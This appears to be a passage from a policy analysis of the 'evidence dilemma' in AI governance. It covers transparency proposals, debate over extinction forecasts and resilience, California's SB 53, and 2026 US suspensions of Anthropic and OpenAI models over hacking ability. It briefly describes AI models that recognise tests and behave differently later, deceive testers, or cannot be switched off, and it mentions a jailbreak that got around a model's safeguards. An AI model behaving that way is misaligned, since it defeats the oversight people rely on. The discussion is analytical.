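| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

Some of these ratings are for proposals, including all six of Brazil's and both American "partly met" ratings. The totals are also rough, because they weight every goal equally. Britain's only point is for its AI institute, which has since produced some of the best public evidence on AI hacking. None of the seven fully required independent risk assessments, and none let courts compare companies' documents.

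The paper answers two objections. The first is that the rules would burden developers. Casper and his co-authors reply that the largest companies had already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. The second is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

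The 15 goals offer less to someone who thinks the danger is close. Documents don't stop a company from releasing a model, so a government that has adopted all 15 goals and nothing else is still waiting, though it is better informed. It could even cite the documents as proof that it is acting, which is much the same tactic that Casper fears from people who call for more research.

### Can governments use estimates of extinction?

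In their 2024 essay on AI existential risk probabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a state that wants to restrict people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept even if they don't share its beliefs. They argue that forecasts of extinction can't supply such reasons, because none of the usual ways of justifying a probability works for them.

Estimates of the risk of extinction by AI rest on personal judgement, and they differ enormously. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but AI risk depends on inventions and political choices that nobody can model in that way.

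Their main example is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them said 1% or less.

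Differences this large can change what a government does. In the earlier model with invented numbers, if the harm is ten times larger (500 instead of 50) and no warning will come, acting early is better for any risk above 0.5%. A minister should then act early if she trusts the median AI expert, but wait if she trusts the median superforecaster.

The minister can't choose between them by checking their track records. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with two imaginary forecasters who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They differ on only 1% of events, so their average scores are almost equal.

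With a floor of ε, the average gap under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, is roughly ε². The effect of luck on an average shrinks only as 1/√N, where N is the number of forecasts. Detecting the gap requires 1/√N to be smaller than ε², so N has to be at least about 1/ε⁴. For ε = 0.01, that is a hundred million forecasts. Someone could therefore exaggerate rare dangers ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

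*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities make people accountable because others can see who predicts AI progress well. That is a good case for forecasting test scores or job losses, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such forecasts can inform policy. It is a weaker case for forecasting extinction, because skill at predicting common events is little evidence of skill at predicting rare ones.

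A reader's comment under the essay makes a better objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. titotal similarly argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend based on deaths from AI so far would probably suggest a very low risk, but would describe today's AI and not the future systems that people worry about.

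Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't make the risk smaller. Someone worried about catastrophe could also reply that a company releasing a dangerous model imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

The argument weakens the International AI Safety Report only to a limited extent, because Bengio never gave a numerical probability for loss of control. The forecasts in the 2026 edition are mostly about milestones, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of that kind. But a government deciding whether to act or wait needs at least a rough idea of how likely the danger is, and Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that nobody can provide a reliable estimate.

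### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could help show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question.

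"AI as Normal Technology" argues that misaligned AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because organisations test a machine on small jobs before they trust it with big ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips quickly steals them, its owner will switch it off long before it runs anything important. The paper treats AI that deceives its testers as an engineering problem, and predicts that better AI will help detect it.

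The hacking incidents of 2026 weaken this argument somewhat, because Anthropic's models attacked real companies before anyone had trusted them with a big job. A model that recognises tests could also pass the small jobs and behave differently later. But ordinary security would have prevented the attacks, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. Most of the policies they suggest would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. These include early warning systems, better defences against known risks, technical experts in government, and a healthy free press. Others, such as encouraging competition and the open release of models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing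 those too, but cautiously and while being ready to change course.

They also see a dilemma, but while Bengio's is about when to act, theirs is about which danger to guard against, since a defence against one can make the other worse. They don't expect evidence to settle the disagreement between the two camps.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI and jobs but not their view of its dangers. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), he argued that AI develops abilities that surprise even its makers, and that this justifies letting governments keep some products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such control would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best ones. To gain more time, a government would have to restrict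 open models and license new ones, and its demands would probably grow as the technology improved.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that security researchers have for years had tools that find software flaws faster than any human, and that defenders gained a lot from them. The jump in Firefox's bug fixes in 2026 suggests that defenders can benefit this way again. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that schools and hospitals are in a worse position. A head start of a few months may also be worth having, since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders one.

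Somebody has to build resilience, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that the American government has done little so far. They blame a political system in which too many people can block a decision. A government that praises resilience but doesn't fund it has, in effect, chosen to wait. Resilience measures also have limits. A laboratory supplier that screens its orders makes a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI. But screening and better hospital security would do little about an AI system that nobody can switch off.

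### What if progress is fast?

People who expect AI to soon transform the world find all this complacent. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and considers better governance and alignment research extremely urgent. She may be right about why the essay is popular, but that doesn't show the essay is wrong.

A more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that resilience takes time to build. Hospitals take years to replace their computers, and legislatures take years to pass laws. If AI capabilities improve much faster than that, slowing AI down may be the only way to build resilience in time. AI has already beaten the median expert forecast on several measures in 2026, which makes this objection stronger than when the essay came out. The objection still isn't decisive, because Narayanan and Kapoor's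 claim about jobs and the economy was always that organisations change slowly, however good the models get. They accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change.

Their position has since moved a little. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation, STABL, and place it on a chart of how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. People who want to protect existing professions and institutions from AI take only the obstacles seriously. STABL's founders want to take both seriously.

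Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They think the usual tests of this are misleading because the tasks have easily checked answers, and AI has improved fastest on tasks of that kind. In their own first tests, they asked AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the tests regularly, partly to get early warning of what AI might do.

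This brings them fairly close to Bengio, who also hoped that early warning would ease the dilemma. The remaining dispute is about what to do until a warning comes, and their tests could help settle it. If reviewers start to accept the agents' papers, people who expected slow progress should change their minds. However, a company could automate research with a private model months before outsiders could test it.

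### The middle position

Bommasani's group has also shifted its position. Its 2024 statement had five priorities, including a better understanding of AI risks, more transparency, and monitoring of harms after release. Casper and his co-authors objected that the plans were too vague and gave regulators no clear role. In July 2025, the group, with three more members, addressed the evidence dilemma directly, arguing that policymakers shouldn't wait passively while evidence is limited, because they can speed up its production.

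The new proposals were more definite. Governments would encourage testing before release, require big AI companies to publish more about their safety practices, and track harms after release. They would also protect independent researchers who study a model by trying to get around its safeguards, which many companies' terms of service forbid. The group even repeated Casper's warning that people have used calls for evidence to justify inaction. By this point, the two sides agreed on most of what governments should do first.

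They all make the false-choice objection, that governments have options besides imposing strict rules or waiting. But the group deferred the hardest part of the dilemma, which is how much evidence should trigger which response. It also observed that standards of evidence vary between fields. Health policy relies on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also uses theoretical forecasts. The standard of evidence a government chooses therefore largely determines its policy. For example, the case for acting on AI-assisted biological weapons looks weak if judged only by the large laboratory trial with novices, but stronger if modelling and computer-based tests also count.

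The group's preference for measuring marginal risk has a similar effect. This approach works well for biological weapons, because researchers can compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Loss of control has no such baseline, because the danger doesn't exist without AI. Strictly requiring evidence of marginal risk would therefore tend to favour delay on loss of control, the risk to which Bengio applied the dilemma in 2025.

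### Do future risks crowd out present harms?

Another objection is that the debate is about the wrong harms. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that focusing on extinction distracts from damage that people can already see. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophes, because these harms come from people using AI in their own interests. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they should have made clearer that resilience is also meant for diffuse harms like these.

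This objection did not fit the 2025 edition well. About 29 of its roughly 95 pages on risks covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the second edition dropped. Bengio and colleagues justify dropping these topics by citing the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the 2023 summit and which emphasised risks at the frontier of AI. But they acknowledge that the declaration also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

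The objection is stronger against the second edition, though not as strong as the list of missing topics suggests. That edition still covers scams, fake sexual images and effects on jobs, all of which concern people now. Many of the policies under discussion, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, would help with both present and future harms. Nobody has shown that attention to catastrophe reduced attention to discrimination. But officials with little time for AI policy have to choose what to read, and they won't learn much about bias from the 2026 edition.

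The loss may matter more to some countries than others. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. The 2026 edition also omits the 2025 edition's section on the global divide in AI research.

Bengio and colleagues leave the broader concerns partly to the UN panel, so their decision looks better if the panel covers those concerns well. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that it doesn't. According to the article, the panel's report largely omits the harms documented in the journalist Maria Ressa's work and treats AI models as if they acted independently, when companies make and sell them.

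The report also lost a good example of the evidence dilemma when it dropped bias. Bias is an established harm, yet its subtler forms are hard to measure, and people have used the lack of evidence as a reason not to act. Casper and his co-authors quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University research centre, who dismissed policy on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem" because there hadn't been "massive evidence" of it.

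## How did governments respond to the framing?

A government can cite the evidence dilemma, act in line with it without citing it, or reject one of its premises. Only a citation is good evidence that the International AI Safety Report influenced a government, because governments worried about acting too early or too late long before Bengio named the problem. The clearest citation comes from California. The US government has not cited the dilemma. It rejected one of the premises in February 2025, when its vice president warned that regulation could destroy the AI industry. Sixteen months later, it acted in line with the dilemma when it forced two AI models off the market over a danger that its order didn't describe.

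### Newsom's veto

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, faced the evidence dilemma in September 2024, four months before the report's first edition came out, and vetoed a state bill called SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of large AI models, and the companies that supplied the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state board to oversee the most advanced models.

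In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main objections to the bill. First, it selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them, so it could miss a smaller, specialised model that was just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. Second, it ignored how people used a model, so a large system doing something basic would have faced the same strict standards as one making critical decisions.

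These complaints concern the bill's design and would apply even if the danger were certain. Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting people, and he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. But he also insisted that any rules rest on empirical evidence, including an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

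Newsom described both possible mistakes, acting too early and acting too late, before Bengio named the problem the "evidence dilemma". The interim report of May 2024 had warned only about acting too late, so it probably wasn't the source of Newsom's reasoning.

Newsom didn't say how much evidence would be enough, and in the short term his veto was a decision to wait while he gathered more. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he announced alongside the veto that he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers on an analysis of the most advanced models. Li led the work with Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment.

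### The experts who quoted the dilemma

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written to advise the state government, appeared as a draft in March 2025 and in final form that June. It quotes Bengio's statement of the dilemma almost in full, then says that the gaps in the evidence "motivate" its interest in public disclosure, access for outside researchers and the reporting of harmful incidents.

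The link is weaker than it looks, though. Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers, had already called for more transparency and for monitoring harms in a 2024 statement with 16 co-authors, so the group might have given much the same advice without reading about the dilemma. Bengio and Arvind Narayanan also reviewed the draft. The scholars who quoted the dilemma were writing in their own capacity. Newsom had asked for their work, but they took no position on any particular bill.

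They added their own broad view of what counts as evidence. They wrote that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. A government that accepts predictions as evidence gets some of its evidence sooner, which makes the dilemma less severe. However, the example makes AI research look more mature than it is. Physicists could calculate what a nuclear weapon would do, but researchers still can't reliably explain why an AI model gives a particular answer.

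The group also reviewed what had happened since the veto, which makes it possible to see what California gained by waiting. In those nine months:

- OpenAI rated the risk from its models as "Medium" for hacking, for autonomy, and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.
- OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on a test, and the company wrote that its models were close to giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats.
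- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks.
- Anthropic put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

This is a lot of new evidence for nine months, but most of it came from companies that published it voluntarily, and it was mainly about what models could do in tests. The later laboratory trial with 153 novices found that models from mid-2025 gave them little practical help, so a legislator who took the virology score as proof of danger would have concluded too much from it.

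### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed a different bill, SB 53, exactly one year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says SB 53 adopts key elements of the expert group's report.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls the law the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI. Developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use to assess those risks. They must also publish transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law protects whistleblowers and calls for a public computing cluster to give researchers access to expensive hardware.

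The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for selecting models by computing power, but he later signed SB 53, which does the same. The expert group had called such thresholds imperfect but often necessary. A badly placed threshold also does less damage under SB 53, where it results in missing or unnecessary paperwork. Under SB 1047, it would have exempted some dangerous models from the required safeguards or placed needless restrictions on harmless ones.

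California moved from what Casper and his co-authors call substantive regulation towards what they call process regulation. The new law makes a timely warning more likely, but it does much less to help the state respond to one. It gives officials no general power to block a model. If a company reported something alarming, they would have to persuade it to hold the model back, find another law that applied, or go back to the legislature.

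The dilemma therefore influenced the law, but indirectly. Experts quoted it and recommended measures that produce evidence, and legislators adopted several of those measures. Legislators and Newsom could have had many other reasons for preferring SB 53, including its lighter burden on an industry that is very important to California. Newsom had pointed out in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based there.

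### Support without the dilemma

Some governments have publicised the International AI Safety Report without discussing its central problem, the evidence dilemma. The Australian government's web page on the second edition lists the main risks and possible speeds of AI progress, and concludes that developers, researchers and policymakers need suitable ways to manage risk. It doesn't mention the dilemma. In a PR Newswire press release for the same edition, the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the work gives governments a strong evidence base for taking "the right decisions today".

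Ministers often say such things in press releases, so Narayan's remark shouldn't carry much weight. Still, it omits the awkward fact that the evidence on several important questions isn't strong.

The EU is the best example of a government that acted in line with the framing without relying on it. Its Code of Practice makes developers produce evidence about risk before they release a model. But the duties behind the Code come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, before the term "evidence dilemma" existed.

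### Paris, February 2025

The first edition came out less than two weeks before the AI Action Summit in Paris, where governments were supposed to discuss it. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It, US Won't Join International Treaty*, he warned that regulation could "kill a transformative industry".

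Vance described the danger of acting early as much worse than Bengio had, because he thought a country could lose its whole AI industry. The report says little about the benefits of AI, so readers couldn't use it to judge this claim.

Vance's speech was a weak answer to the other half of the dilemma, the risk of waiting for more evidence, because the value of an industry doesn't show that a government could still deal with a danger later. A person could accept everything he said about the downsides of regulation and still want to act early against a sufficiently large risk.

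The summit's declaration avoided the question in a different way, by calling for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe. A government could support all five aims without deciding how much evidence it needed before restricting AI.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration, for different reasons. The American refusal fitted Vance's general opposition to heavy regulation. Britain at first gave no explanation, according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. A government spokesperson later said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address harder questions of national security.

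The International AI Safety Report was a separate document that Britain had commissioned, and neither refusal was a judgment on it. But the mood in Paris was clearly shifting towards waiting to regulate. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* describes the summit as a major shift in policy, in which even the EU backed away from its strictest proposals. It attributes the growing divisions to competition between countries and to powerful open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

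### The missing American name

The American member of the first edition's advisory panel came from the US Department of Commerce. That edition came out nine days after President Trump took office, so the previous administration had taken part in nearly all of the work. The United States is missing from the second edition.

Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on earlier versions of the 2026 text but declined to sign the final one. He didn't say why, and the Department of Commerce did not answer questions about the decision. The officials may have objected to the content. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, so they may also have been avoiding international projects in general.

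The absence of the United States does not mean it rejected the evidence dilemma. The panel that advised Bengio and colleagues endorsed no policy, so a country could lend its name without accepting the framing. The United States' actions four months later are better evidence of its position.

### Taking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The administration changed its approach after the release of Mythos, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic had restricted in April. On PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, a journalist described the earlier approach as "laissez-faire" and said that Mythos "changed all of those conversations". If so, officials responded to a demonstrated capability, and there is no sign that the International AI Safety Report persuaded them.

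Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It instructs agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using secret tests of hacking ability. The order rules out using the scheme to create compulsory licences.

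Much of the order concerns defence. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, and to set up a clearinghouse that checks software flaws and coordinates repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan would call this resilience, and it would be useful even if officials had overestimated the new models.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those it employed, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The only quick way to comply was to switch the models off for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that this was the goal.

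The evidence Anthropic received was thin. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials described the evidence only verbally. It concerned a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Someone had apparently asked Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

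Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing this down, but some outsiders agreed with it. Security experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. Reuters reported that security leaders at large American companies wanted the restrictions lifted because the restrictions were making it harder to defend against attacks.

The origin of the warning is also disputed. Axios reported that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found the jailbreak and told the administration. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was understood to have raised concerns about advanced models in general. The article also said that agencies within the same department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch days before its release.

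A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests after learning of the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, then rejected Anthropic's first fixes as inadequate. After further changes, the models became available again on 1 July. The official didn't say what the tests had found, so the government may have had better evidence than Anthropic described.

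The suspension was a pre-emptive measure in the International AI Safety Report's sense, and the risk of it being ineffective seems at least as serious as the risk of it being unnecessary. If the jailbreak was dangerous but rival models could do the same things, removing two models would have prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used another one, and defenders would have lost two of their best tools. But a short suspension is easy to reverse, and even weak evidence can justify such a measure when the possible harm is large, provided the measure would prevent some of it.

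Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law that set out a fair and transparent process for doing so. It also argued that if any narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, companies could hardly release new models, since no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak. That argument is convincing for narrow jailbreaks, but it wouldn't apply to a method that unlocked most of a model's dangerous abilities. Nobody had found such a method for Fable 5.

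### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next release, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

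There was more public evidence this time, though it came from the developer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the company's flagship model performed about as well as Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below its "Critical" threshold. The company also admitted that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model.

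| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Days after Fable 5's release | Before release |
| What it did | Ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals | Asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of partners |
| Reported reason | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | Hacking ability similar to that of Mythos |
| Public evidence | Anthropic's description of the jailbreak | OpenAI's own test results |
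| Time until wider release | 19 days | About two weeks |

The request to OpenAI is easier to defend. Officials had seen the model in advance, its test results gave their concern some support, and a limited release let some people who defend computer systems use it while testing continued. OpenAI complied, but objected to making this kind of process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from many users, including defenders.

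In both cases, officials acted on evidence of what a model could do, before anyone had shown that the model had caused serious harm. However, the executive order does not mention the evidence dilemma, and neither company's account suggests that officials relied on it. The administration's actions were consistent with the dilemma's warning about waiting for more evidence, although the vice president had earlier devoted a speech to the risk of acting too soon.

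### A secret framework

Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September. Outsiders have learned about it mostly from people who attended meetings on it.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models, which people can use only through the developer, if they have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. The review can last up to 30 days and would involve officials from several agencies. It requires high-security storage for the model, limits on employees' access, and detailed logs of who uses it.

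The framework excludes open models. This is odd given the dilemma, because nobody can recall an open model after release, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening. The exclusion makes more sense if the aim is to control only the most capable systems, since open models are usually somewhat behind closed ones. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the gap is short, so a danger officials find in a closed model could soon appear in an open model they have promised not to restrict.

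Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). There is a reasonable case for hiding the tests themselves, because a detailed test of hacking ability could help an attacker, and a developer could train a model to pass it. The case for hiding the definitions and procedure is much weaker.

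The secrecy also means that the government may now know things that outside researchers, other countries and even some developers don't. This might help officials make better decisions, but nobody outside government could tell whether they had acted on strong evidence or on a rumour from a competitor.

### Delhi and Geneva

The second edition came out about two weeks before the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. Its press release said the findings would inform the discussions there, but that doesn't show that they did. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote in his foreword that safety is closely tied to inclusion and fair access, which is a different concern from the timing of regulation.

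His concern does affect how a country might weigh the two mistakes. According to the press release, less than 10% of the population uses AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A rule that delays a useful system deprives these countries of a benefit they don't yet have and may have few other ways of getting. But they would also share the damage from a biological attack or a failure of control that started elsewhere, despite having had little influence over the developers.

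Bengio and his co-chair put the dilemma to governments that summer, when they presented the UN panel's preliminary report at a UN meeting in Geneva. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the EU's representative called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The American speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. Her government had taken two models offline only weeks earlier, so its domestic policy was more cautious than her speech.

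### After the midterms

Congress has mostly chosen to wait. The Republican-led Congress focused on promoting AI and declined to pass laws restricting it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and plan to introduce many bills on AI systems and data centres from January 2027. In early December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still described plans rather than laws.

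*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), written the day after the election, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although AI hadn't decided most people's votes. Voters also passed more than 30 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Data centres are easier to legislate on than loss of control, because people can see the buildings and read their electricity bills, and legislators don't have to wait for a laboratory to establish that the problem exists.

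Trump could still veto any federal bill. Hashim thought the Democrats might hold 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House of Representatives. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes this obstacle in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. He expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. A disclosure law like California's might qualify, since it restricts little and would give Congress more evidence for later decisions. However, Trump would have to accept public reporting by AI companies even though his administration hasn't published the framework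 it uses to test their models.
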